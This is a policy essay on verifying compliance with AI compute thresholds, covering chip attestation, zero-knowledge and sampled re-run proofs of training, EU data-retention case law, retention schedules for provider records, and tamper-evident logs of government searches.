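Attestation moves trust from the company that runs the chips to the company that makes them. NVIDIA installs the keys, signs the firmware and offers the service that checks the reports. Anyone who stole its master keys, or forced the company to misuse them, could produce convincing false reports. An American regulator may accept this risk, but the Chinese government would have good reason not to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside chips, and calls for thoroughly vetted, open-source designs. Petrie and colleagues also want an open design, with a supply chain that every party can monitor.

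Many chips can't produce these reports. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for AI chips with the H100 generation, so its older A100s lack it. Google's own AI chips don't support it yet either, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic trains and runs models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. Baker and colleagues note that insecure chips may need replacing, but that some could be fitted with separate monitoring devices. Until that happens, a regulator would need bills and power readings for part of almost any large fleet. Attestation also doesn't cover chips that their owner never declared.

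NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, so a skilled owner with unsupervised access to the hardware might be able to falsify its reports. This matters most when a company trains in its own data center, which is where a regulator most needs attestation. Confidential computing protects a customer from the data center's owner, but here the owner is the company under scrutiny. An independent provider's customer never touches the hardware, but the regulator can already rely on the provider's bill.

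*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. For companies, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For governments, the aim is for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals on nuclear material. On this view, attestation reduces the number of inspections but doesn't replace them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a later paper by the same author on the use of trained models, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 mechanisms, but rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

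The signatures must also stay trustworthy for years. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. A signing method built into a chip can be hard to change, and replacing it may mean replacing the chip. A regulator could protect its archive by adding its own post-quantum signature to each receipt on arrival, which would later show that the receipt existed before anyone could forge it.

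### Reporting that could expand later

The main civil-liberties objection is that once millions of chips can report on their use, a later government could lower the threshold, ask about content as well as size, or make chips block work it dislikes, all without anyone installing anything new. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over computing, and that established AI companies could use it to hold back academic and open-source research.

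NVIDIA built attestation to protect customers' data, but its use has already spread. Nertney and Gilson describe extending it to monitoring whole fleets of chips and to reports sent outside the customer's own channel. These are commercial tools for running data centers, and nothing suggests that governments receive the data. But they show how easily engineers can find new uses for a reporting function once it exists.

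Petrie and colleagues reply that their design limits who can change the rules. The hardware and software would be open source, so outsiders could see what the chip was able to report. Enforcement would be optional, and the power to set rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that had to agree on them. The design could permanently allow certain workloads, whatever rules came later. Nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely, because it would be separate from the guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

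These safeguards would make a quiet expansion difficult, but they wouldn't stop a legislative majority from openly approving one. The proposal also depends on regular updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working if its owner failed to install new firmware every three months or so. This would limit how long security flaws remain unfixed, but it would also let whoever signs the updates impose new rules on every chip within about three months.

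A more cautious design would let the manufacturer issue security fixes by itself but require the owner's consent or a new law for any change to what the chip reports. The chip could also have no way to contact the regulator, so the owner would have to retrieve each signed statement and send it. The owner could then read every statement before sending it, and would notice if the chip started to include more than the law required.

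## Proving compliance without revealing the training run

A regulator that relies on remote attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. A cryptographic proof avoids this by letting a developer convince a regulator that a statement about its computing is true, such as "this run took fewer than 10^26 operations", without revealing anything else. But proofs about training still take an extremely large amount of computation to produce, and they cannot show that the figures used in them were genuine.

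### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a number that the developer calculates from a secret figure and publishes. It is called "hiding" if nobody can work out the secret figure from it, and "binding" if the developer can't later claim that it was calculated from a different figure.

One common type of commitment combines the figure v with a random number r by calculating 2^v × 3^r and keeping the remainder after division by a prime, here 23. Suppose a provider bills a developer for 6 units of computing, where one unit is 10^25 operations. The regulator wants to check that the developer's declaration matches the bill without seeing either figure. The developer commits to 6 using the random number 4 and publishes the remainder of 2^6 × 3^4, which is 9. Nobody can work out the 6 from the 9, because 2^7 × 3^8 also leaves 9, and a similar combination exists for every other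 figure. With numbers this small, the developer could also find that combination and claim to have committed to 7. Real systems use numbers so large that finding a second combination would take impossibly long.

The provider commits to 6 with the random number 1, publishes 2^6 × 3^1, which reduces to 8, and tells the developer which random number it used. If both commitments contain the same figure, dividing one by the other cancels the powers of 2 and leaves a power of 3. Here 9 divided by 8 is 4, because 8 × 4 = 32, which reduces to 9. And 4 is what remains of 3^3. The developer therefore has to show that it knows the exponent, 3, which it can do without disclosing it:

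1. The developer picks a random number, 5, and sends 3^5, which reduces to 13.
2. The regulator replies with a random challenge, 10.
3. The developer sends 5 + 10 × 3 = 35, which it can shorten to 2 because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The regulator checks that 3^2 equals 13 × 4^10. Both reduce to 9.

If the two figures differed, the developer would know no such exponent and could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. With full-size numbers, its chance of cheating successfully is negligible. The proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning that the regulator learns nothing about the exponent from the exchange. This is because the regulator could have invented an equally convincing exchange alone, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating an opening message to fit them. The developer could safely have disclosed the exponent in this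 simple case, but in the next proof that would reveal the secret.

### Proving that usage stays under a threshold

Multiplying commitments of this type produces a commitment to the sum of their figures. Suppose the developer also bought 3 units from Provider B, which commits to that figure using the random number 8 and publishes the result, 2. The regulator multiplies the two providers' commitments, 8 and 2, and gets 16. Because 2^9 × 3^9 also reduces to 16, this is a commitment to the total of 9 units, and the regulator has calculated it without learning either provider's figure or the total.

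The developer shows that the total doesn't exceed a threshold of 10 units by proving that the gap, 10 minus the total, isn't negative. It writes the gap in binary and commits to each digit separately, and the regulator checks that the committed digits combine to give the right gap. The developer then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 through two exchanges like the one above, one for each possible value. The rules let it fake one of the two without the regulator knowing which. A developer over the threshold can't complete the proof, because a negative gap wraps around to a number with far more digits than the rules allow. An ordinary computer can produce the proof in well under a second.

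The proof shows only that the arithmetic is correct, so it would be just as valid if the first provider's meter had recorded 0.6 units instead of 6. The risk of false figures is greatest with a firm that trains on its own chips, because it would be committing to figures it had recorded itself. The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could supply better figures, but then the claim depends on the tamper-proof enclosure around the chip. The proof also can't show whether the developer left a provider out of the total.

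An independent provider could tell the regulator that a customer was under the threshold, so the cryptography adds little when there is only one provider. It is more useful when a customer splits its work among several providers that don't want to share their figures with each other or with a foreign government.

### What a proof of training shows

A proof of training is much more ambitious. It shows that a committed model is the result of applying a stated procedure to a committed dataset for a stated number of steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, by Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), sets out the claim precisely. If θ_t stands for the model's weights after t steps, each step follows the rule:

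θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t × (gradient of the loss on batch t)

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error, or loss, fastest, and η_t is the step size. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the initial weights, a hash of the training program and a commitment to the dataset. It later proves that applying this rule, or a more elaborate version of it, to some sequence of batches from that dataset turns the initial weights into the final ones. Each step's proof contains hashes of the model before and after, so the developer can't skip a step. The software combines all the steps into one proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which the regulator can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

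Multiplying the number of steps by the operations in each step gives only the compute used after the stated starting point. If the initial weights came from an earlier run, the proof leaves out that run's compute. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would have to require the developer to start from random weights, or from a model whose training the developer had also proved. Even then, the proof would not cover any other models the developer had trained.

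To prove compliance without revealing the training run, the developer rewrites training as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n rounds of challenge and response, so a million terms need 20 rounds. For functions such as exponentials, the developer shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

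These techniques make proofs quick to check but slow to produce, because the developer has to process every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

Whole-number arithmetic rounds differently from the arithmetic AI chips normally use, so a developer that trains in the usual way and then proves a whole-number version has proved a slightly different calculation. Akgül and colleagues instead trained with the proof-friendly approximations, which made their models about 2 to 3 percent worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

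### What the proofs cost

In 2023, Garg and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. One of them, Policharla (2024), presented the work in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* as a response to coming regulation such as the EU AI Act. *zkDL* (2023) reported proving each training step of a neural network with 10 million parameters in under a second on a GPU. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), took about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier.

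Proofs for language models mostly cover LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended such proofs to models with 13 billion parameters, using a system now called VeriLoRA. The most recent proofs cover the finished model instead of its training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a model performs on a test.

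| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues, October 2025 | One LoRA step | Not reported | 2–4 GPUs with 80 GB each | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, measured in 2026 | One LoRA step | 7 billion | One A100 with 80 GB | 253 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, measured in 2026 | One LoRA step | 13 billion | One A100 with 80 GB | 327 seconds |
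| Liang and colleagues, October 2026 | Main operations of one test | 13 billion | One A100 with 40 GB | 131 seconds |

The VeriLoRA measurements come from Xia and colleagues, who found that proving the 7-billion-parameter step took about 11,100 times as long as performing it. The system's developers had put the slowdown at roughly 1,000 times. Wang is an author of both papers, so the higher figure doesn't come from a competing group.

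With a similar slowdown, the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about 2,700 years to prove every step of their 90-day training run. Finishing the proof in 90 days would take 222 million chips, more than a hundred times as many as the largest developer had at the end of 2025. The slowdown would probably be greater for full training than for LoRA, because every weight changes. Baker and colleagues earlier estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times, which would mean more than 120,000 years. Even if new methods cut the measured slowdown a hundredfold, the proof would take 27 years.

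Proving only a sample of steps would still take too much computation at this overhead. For a run of one million steps, proving just 100 would take more computation than the whole run.

Liang and colleagues avoid this problem because the computation their proof requires doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score. The proof can't show whether a run exceeded a compute threshold, but it would suit a regulator that used pretraining loss as a trigger, because the developer could prove its loss without handing over the model. The regulator would still need to know that the developer had submitted its strongest model and hadn't trained it to do badly on the test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me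 Anything*, by Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), also finds that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to on-demand audits.

### Re-running a random sample of the work

Re-running a step costs about as much as the original step, which is thousands of times cheaper than proving it. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using this to check large training runs. Baker and colleagues develop the idea for agreements between rival governments. It would work as follows:

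1. The developer divides its work into segments. For each one, it stores the starting weights, data, code and result, and sends the regulator a hash of the record.
2. After receiving the hashes, the regulator picks some segments at random.
3. The developer loads those records into a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside.
4. The cluster checks the records against the hashes, re-runs the segments, and reports only whether the results match.
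5. Both sides watch as the cluster's memory is erased.

If a share f of the records is false and the regulator checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

This assumes that the regulator samples a small part of a long run and that re-running a false record always exposes it.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
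|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, so shorter segments reduce the computing needed for checking. If the developer divides the 90-day run into 10,000 segments, 299 checks repeat 3 percent of the work, which would use 600 chips for 90 days. With a million segments, the same checks repeat 0.03 percent. But the developer would have to store more copies of its weights. One copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would take 8.1 petabytes and a million would take 810 petabytes. The developer could store fewer copies and recreate the missing ones when the regulator asks for them, but this would require more computing.

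An honest record may also fail to match, because AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. If this caused a mismatch in one segment in a thousand, a sample of 299 would contain at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. A regulator should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to check further. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that forcing the chips to give identical results slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight H100s.

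A match shows that a record is reproducible, but the work may still have a hidden purpose. One open problem that Baker and colleagues list is how to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial re-run.

Building a cluster that rival governments both trust is also hard. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that repeated calculations and cross-checks could replace most of that trust. A related design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, tentatively favors re-running calculations in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup once they mature. A domestic regulator has an easier problem, since it could inspect machines at the developer's own site and keep them in a locked room.

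Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs instead of the trusted cluster. During training, the developer's chips would hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device chosen by the auditor would hash the traffic between machines, so the developer couldn't submit records of a run that never happened. When the auditor picked a step, the developer would re-run it on ordinary chips and prove that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct and matched the hashes. The proof would cover the chips' actual arithmetic rather than a whole-number version of it.

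They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, excluding the cost of generating the proofs, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that activate only some of their weights for each word, all of which matter to leading developers. Xia and colleagues report that a working system for fine-tuning, which commits to intermediate results and re-runs samples in trusted hardware, slowed training by 11 to 36 percent.

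### Showing that no large run took place

A developer may need to prove that it has not carried out a training run above the threshold. Proofs about its declared runs are not enough, because it could have trained another model on the same chips at a different time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the developer has to account for enough of its chip-hours that too few remain for a hidden run above the threshold.

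At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. To show that it has not done a run of this size, a developer must therefore account for enough of its chip use to leave fewer than 28 million chip-hours unexplained.

| H100s in use | Chip-hours in a year | Share the developer must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 million | None |
| 5,000 | 44 million | 36% |
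| 20,000 | 175 million | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 billion | 99.7% |

The largest developers, which matter most to the regulator, would have to account for almost all of their computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives accounting for more than 95 percent of computation as one way to be confident that a ban on training would slow it substantially, and its author knows of no prototype that has reached that level. Even 95 percent would be too little for a developer with a million H100s, because at 40 percent utilization the remaining 5 percent could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for six runs at the threshold.

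The developer also has an incentive to exaggerate how much computing its innocent work needs. It could claim that serving a chatbot takes 1,000 chips when 700 would be enough, and train on the other 300. Proofs don't necessarily prevent this. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer chooses weights so that a seemingly large model reduces to a much smaller one, while the proof of its answers remains valid. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with readings from power sensors, but this requires knowing how efficiently each job could have run, which they list as an unsolved problem.

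Accounting for nearly every chip-hour conflicts with data minimization, even if each proof reveals nothing. A large fleet may spend most of its time serving users, so the developer would have to keep records of their conversations in case the regulator sampled them. A cloud provider would need similar records from customers who have nothing to do with large training runs.

Making large training runs impossible on most chips may be better than recording what every chip did. Scher and Thiergart propose letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the data that chips exchange during a large training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) takes a similar approach. It argues that work such as answering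 users can naturally be divided into separate compartments, while frontier training can't, and it introduces protocols to check, without revealing confidential work, that the compartments are separate. Neither method would need a record of what users asked.

These methods cover only chips that the regulator knows about. Petrie and colleagues suggest their hardware could show that a particular set of chips had never been used to train a model above a threshold, but a developer could still own other chips. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and a model can now be trained across several small sites. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. Cryptography can't replace these measures, because a hidden data center produces no records to check.

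### Which claims developers can prove

| Claim | Can a developer prove it in December 2026? | What the proof depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Committed usage figures add up to less than the threshold | Yes | Honest meters and a complete list of providers |
| A committed model achieves a stated score | At small scale: main operations, up to 13 billion parameters | The developer submitting the right model |
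| A model results from a stated fine-tuning process | At small scale, at up to thousands of times the normal cost | A known starting model |
| A frontier model results from a stated training run | Not yet | Much cheaper proofs, or sampling with a trusted cluster |
| No run above the threshold took place on known chips | Not yet for large fleets | Accounting for nearly all chip-hours, or limits on the links between chips |
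| No such run took place anywhere | No, and cryptography alone can't prove it | Finding every large group of chips |

A regulator could require developers to commit to records of their large runs now by hashing them. The hashes would let the regulator check a run years later, when proofs take less computation or a trusted cluster exists. Xia and colleagues recommend research on this approach, which they call "commit first, prove later". Its drawback is that the developer has to keep the weights, data and code, which a thief would most want to steal, until someone checks them.

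## Limiting how long customer records are kept

Someone could steal customer records kept for later checks or use them for a new purpose, just as they could with a developer's training records. Deleting a record prevents this but also stops investigators from using it. A thief who breaks into a provider that keeps login records for five years gets about five times as many as they would if the provider kept them for one year.

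### Periods in existing rules

The 2024 American proposal would have required cloud providers to keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. The Commerce Department thought law enforcement would need that long if it later suspected that someone had used the account for an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security had issued no final rule by February 2026.

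American banks keep such records for longer under customer-identification rules. The Treasury proposed to renew these rules unchanged in FinCEN's 2024 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request*. European rules on phone and internet records vary widely, as Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) show in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

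| Rule | Records | Period | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Evidence of identity and how the provider checked it | 2 years | Customer last uses or closes the account |
| US bank rules | Name, address and other identifying details | 5 years | Account closes |
| US bank rules | Notes on how the bank verified them | 5 years | Bank makes the record |
| EU Data Retention Directive, 2006 (annulled) | Phone and internet traffic and location data | 6 months to 2 years | Communication takes place |
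| Italy, for terrorism and organized crime | Phone and internet traffic data | 6 years | Communication takes place |

When a retention period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. If a customer opened an account in 2026 and used it until 2036, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to keep the customer's original identity records until 2038, two years after the account was last used.

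### The EU rulings on data retention

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has developed the most detailed law on how long governments may require companies to keep customer records. Its cases mostly concern location data and traffic data, which show who communicated with whom, when and by what means.

**Digital Rights Ireland (2014).** A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data for six months to two years, for use against serious crime. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaigning company, challenged the retention rules in Ireland, and more than 11,000 people brought a similar case in Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) annulled the directive. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the directive interfered very seriously with the rights to private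 life and data protection, and went further than was strictly necessary. It covered everyone, including people with no link to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It also set the same range of retention periods for all types of data, regardless of how useful each type was, and did not ensure that companies irreversibly destroyed the data afterwards.

**Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016).** The day after the 2014 ruling, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop retaining data under Swedish law, and the regulator ordered it to resume. In a parallel British case, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a law that let the government order companies to retain data for up to 12 months. The Court held that national laws could not require the general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, because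 this made retention the rule when it had to be the exception. Countries could still require targeted retention to fight serious crime, for example in particular areas. Except in emergencies, a court or independent body had to approve access to the data in advance.

**La Quadrature du Net (2020).** Digital-rights groups and others challenged French and Belgian retention laws, which the governments defended partly as protection against terrorism. The Court ruled that retaining more revealing data requires a more serious aim. A country facing a genuine threat to national security could order companies to retain all traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to independent review. To fight serious crime, it could require them to retain everyone's source IP addresses, the internet addresses from which people connect. To fight crime of any kind, it could require them to keep customers'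 basic identity details, which reveal little about private life by themselves.

Retention for national security has a time limit, but officials can keep renewing the period, so the retention may never end. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital-rights groups, say in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (2026) that this kind of retention has in effect become permanent in France and Denmark.

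**SpaceNet (2022).** Germany had tried to comply by shortening its retention periods to ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data, with strict rules on security and access. SpaceNet, an internet provider, and Telekom Deutschland challenged the law. The Court held that this was still general retention and therefore unlawful for fighting crime. Even a few weeks of data can reveal a lot about someone's private life, and rules on access can't justify keeping the data.

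**Hadopi (2024).** The French agency Hadopi warned people whose internet connections had been used to share copyrighted works. Copyright holders gave it the IP addresses, and internet providers supplied the matching names. La Quadrature du Net and other groups challenged the system. The Court allowed general retention of IP addresses, even for ordinary offenses, if companies keep them strictly apart from identity details and other traffic data. A public body other than the one seeking access must regularly check this separation. The Court reasoned that the interference is not serious if nobody can combine the data into a picture of someone's life, and that an IP address may be the only way to identify an online offender. Hadopi needed prior approval only before linking a person to repeated infringements in a way that could reveal private information.

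Keeping names apart from pseudonymous compute reports follows the same principle.

### The Commission's plans in 2026

The EU has had no common data retention law since 2014. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), the European Commission had hoped to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and possibly propose a new law by the end of June. By July it had published neither, and at least one influential government had reservations. Most member states want data kept for about a year, and for at least six months.

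A new EU data retention law could cover some compute providers. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* lists hosting and cloud storage among the services under consideration. Microsoft has asked the European Commission to consider exempting providers that serve businesses.

The Court may also relax its own rules. In September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, proposed extending the Hadopi approach to all traffic and location data. His opinion isn't binding, and the judgment will follow, according to CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Berthélémy and Lund think his proposal would weaken the protections built up since 2014. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, had already argued that the Hadopi reasoning can't justify retaining these more revealing data.

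Even Szpunar would reject the Belgian law at issue, partly because it let companies decide which data were necessary and sometimes extend the retention period. A compute scheme would have the same defect if it required providers to keep records "as long as necessary".

### Applying the tests to compute records

The table applies the rulings' four main tests to two kinds of compute record, assuming that European law treats such records like communications data.

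| Test | Login records of every customer | Usage totals of customers above 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Is retention general or targeted? | General | Targeted by an objective criterion |
| Is the aim serious enough for what the data reveal? | Probably only for serious crime or national security | Probably, since totals reveal little about individuals |
| Is retention strictly necessary? | Doubtful, since most records will never matter | Easier to show, since the totals are what the regulator needs |
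| Does a court or independent body approve access? | Needed, at least when records could reveal private life | Less clearly needed |

One reading is that the tests barely apply to large compute customers. Most of the rulings interpret a directive on electronic communications, and chip rental isn't a phone or internet service. Heim and colleagues also note that the EU's general data protection law protects individuals but typically places fewer limits on data about companies. In *Schecke*, a 2010 case about farm subsidies, the Court held that a company could claim the Charter's protection for personal data only if its official name identified a person. A monthly total of chip-hours also doesn't reveal anyone's friends, health or movements.

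The other reading focuses on the people behind the accounts. An administrator's login times are personal data even if the customer is a large company, and some small customers are freelancers or students. The annulled directive covered data about both companies and individuals, according to *EU Data Retention Directive*, a Library of Congress report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland* notes that the claimant was itself a company, but this is weak evidence because the company was campaigning for the public's rights.

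A 2022 case about airline passengers provides better evidence. EU law required national authorities to keep passenger records for five years and mask the names after six months. The Court held that after six months, authorities could keep a passenger's records only if they had objective evidence connecting that passenger to a risk of terrorism or serious crime. The strict-necessity test therefore also covers records that businesses other than phone and internet companies collect from their customers.

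The second reading is more convincing for login records and the first for usage totals. A designer with European customers should therefore limit whose login records providers must keep before shortening the retention period, because SpaceNet suggests that a rule covering everyone is unlawful even if the period is short.

### When harm appears after the records are gone

Suppose a start-up trains a model on 5,000 rented H100s for 60 days, using just over 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilization. It publishes the weights under an invented name. Eighteen months after training ends, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and investigators want to know who made it.

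They can roughly estimate how much compute the model took from its size, and when training ended from its knowledge of recent events. If providers still had monthly usage totals, each could list the customers that had used about that much compute around that time, and the list would probably be short. But the providers deleted the totals after 12 months, six months before anyone had a reason to ask for them.

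Providers may still have invoices for tax purposes. Searching those would mean going through many customers' bills, so deleting the totals could lead to a more intrusive investigation. If the 12 months had instead started when the account closed, and the start-up had kept a small account open for another nine months, the provider would have kept the totals until the twenty-first month.

Short retention periods are less safe for AI than police experience implies. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, figures from 2011 suggested that about 90 percent of the communications data police requested was no more than six months old. But a suspect's phone calls often take place around the time of the crime, while a developer may release a model months after training it and people may misuse it for years. The age of the data police request also depends on what has been kept. They most often ask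 for data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and three to six months old elsewhere.

Civil-society groups prefer a "quick freeze", in which officials order a company to preserve records it already has. Spain, Italy and Poland allow such orders for an initial 90 days. An order after the hospital attack would come too late, because the usage totals would no longer exist, but the regulator could issue one as soon as a powerful model of unknown origin appears. If the start-up published its model two months after training, the regulator could order providers to preserve the totals of every customer that had used more than 10^25 operations in the previous six months. This would preserve the evidence without requiring providers to keep everyone's records for long, but it depends on someone recognizing the model's importance early.

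The evidence that longer retention solves crimes is limited. In a 2020 study for the Commission, law enforcement agencies could not give reliable figures on how many cases had depended on retained data. However, a 2026 study of 11 EU countries found that crime began to fall at least a year after they introduced retention, apparently because of deterrence rather than more arrests. Similarly, a developer might be more likely to declare a run if it knows that its usage total will stay on file.

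### A schedule for each kind of record

A scheme can keep the few facts investigators are most likely to need and delete the rest much sooner. The periods below are one possible compromise for a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Record | Period starts | Length | What remains afterwards | Who confirms deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of identity documents | Provider completes the check | 30 days | Verified name and owner, and the type of evidence | Outside auditor |
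| Verified name and owner | Account closes | 5 years | Nothing | Outside auditor |
| Login times and internet addresses | Each login | 6 months | Nothing | Outside auditor |
| Usage totals, customers above 10^24 operations a year | End of each month | 5 years | Anonymous national totals | Outside auditor |
| Usage totals, other customers | End of each month | 12 months | Anonymous national totals | Outside auditor |
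| Technical logs | End of each month | 90 days | Average utilization | Outside auditor |
| Reports sent to the government | Training run ends | 5 years | Anonymous national totals | Inspector outside the regulator |

The second row covers only customers whose identity the provider had to verify because they approached the threshold. Providers would make the same deletions in their own billing systems, except where tax law requires them to keep the records.

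Under this schedule, investigators in the hospital case would find the start-up's usage total and verified owner, but not its login records. That information is usually enough to identify a company, but much less useful for catching a hacker who rented one server under a false name. A regulator that wanted to catch such hackers would need login records to be kept longer, which brings legal risk in Europe.

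Technical logs may have to be kept longer when they support an intermediary's verdict. If the regulator chooses once a year which cases to re-check, some logs must be kept for more than a year. If it chooses every month, 90 days is enough.

Each record should also have one end date, even if the government uses it for several purposes. Berthélémy and Lund report that Szpunar objects to the current European rules partly because companies must keep a separate data set for each purpose, which increases the risk of theft or misuse. A provider that stores the same usage total once for export control and once for early warning could easily delete one copy and forget the other.

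The retention schedule needs an exception for open investigations and lawsuits, but a preservation order should name particular records and expire unless a judge renews it. Otherwise, officials could extend the order indefinitely, and a log meant to be deleted after 90 days could become permanent.

### Checking that deletion happened

A rule that relies on staff remembering to delete files will often fail. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* cites a 2024 survey in which fewer than half of organizations had fully or partly automated their retention processes. Backups make deletion harder, because a provider can delete a record from its main database and still have copies on several other machines.

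A provider can encrypt each month's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy encrypted with the key unreadable, including the backups. An auditor can check the key system's log and try to open a sample of expired records. The auditor can't prove that nobody copied the key or the readable records beforehand, so the law should also penalize a provider that is later found to have kept either.

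When a provider deletes its records, the government still has any copies it received. American agencies generally can't destroy official records until the National Archives has approved a schedule for them, so a compute law should itself limit how long the regulator can keep its copies. The same limit should apply to any other agency that receives one. Otherwise, the police could keep a training report indefinitely, even if the regulator had to delete it after five years.

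## Recording and auditing government searches

Officials can ask to search providers' records until the providers delete them. Someone else has to be able to check that each search had a proper reason, which requires a log. But the officials who make the searches usually keep the log too, and customers often don't know that a search took place.

### A search from request to audit

Suppose a powerful model appears and no developer has declared a run that could have produced it. An official wants to know which customers of a particular provider used more than 10^26 operations in the first half of the year. The search could go as follows:

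1. The official writes down the purpose, the section of the law that allows the search, the exact question and the dates it covers.
2. Someone outside the investigation approves or refuses it. A senior colleague could approve a search of usage totals. Names, login records and anything about the content of a run should need a judge or an independent body, as EU law often requires anyway.
3. The provider runs the search on its own machines and returns the narrowest answer that settles the question. Here that would be two customer codes and their totals, without the bills.
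4. The regulator and the provider each enter the search in a separate log.
5. An outside auditor compares the logs and reviews the reasons.
6. The customers receive notice, immediately or after a delay, and the regulator publishes counts of its searches.

A provider could let officials search its records through an interface that accepts only a few kinds of question and rejects any without an approval number, so officials wouldn't need direct access to the database. Lu describes a similar restriction at Amazon Web Services, where staff can maintain confidential machines only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives them access to customer data.

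Several narrow searches can together reveal a lot about a customer. If an official may ask only whether a customer's total exceeds some figure, each answer can halve the possible range, so ten answers can pick out one value from 1,024. The auditor therefore has to review all the searches about a customer together, so the log needs a code that links them.

### Making the log hard to alter

The keeper of an ordinary log can edit it. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The keeper could still hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes. To make this detectable, the keeper has to publish the latest hash regularly in a place it doesn't control, such as an official gazette. A forged log would not match a hash that other people had already copied.

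Checking a single entry against a long chain is slow because the auditor must work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The keeper hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. With eight entries, A to H, the hashes of A and B produce a hash called AB, those of C and D produce CD, and AB and CD produce ABCD. The other four entries produce EFGH in the same way, and ABCD and EFGH produce the root.

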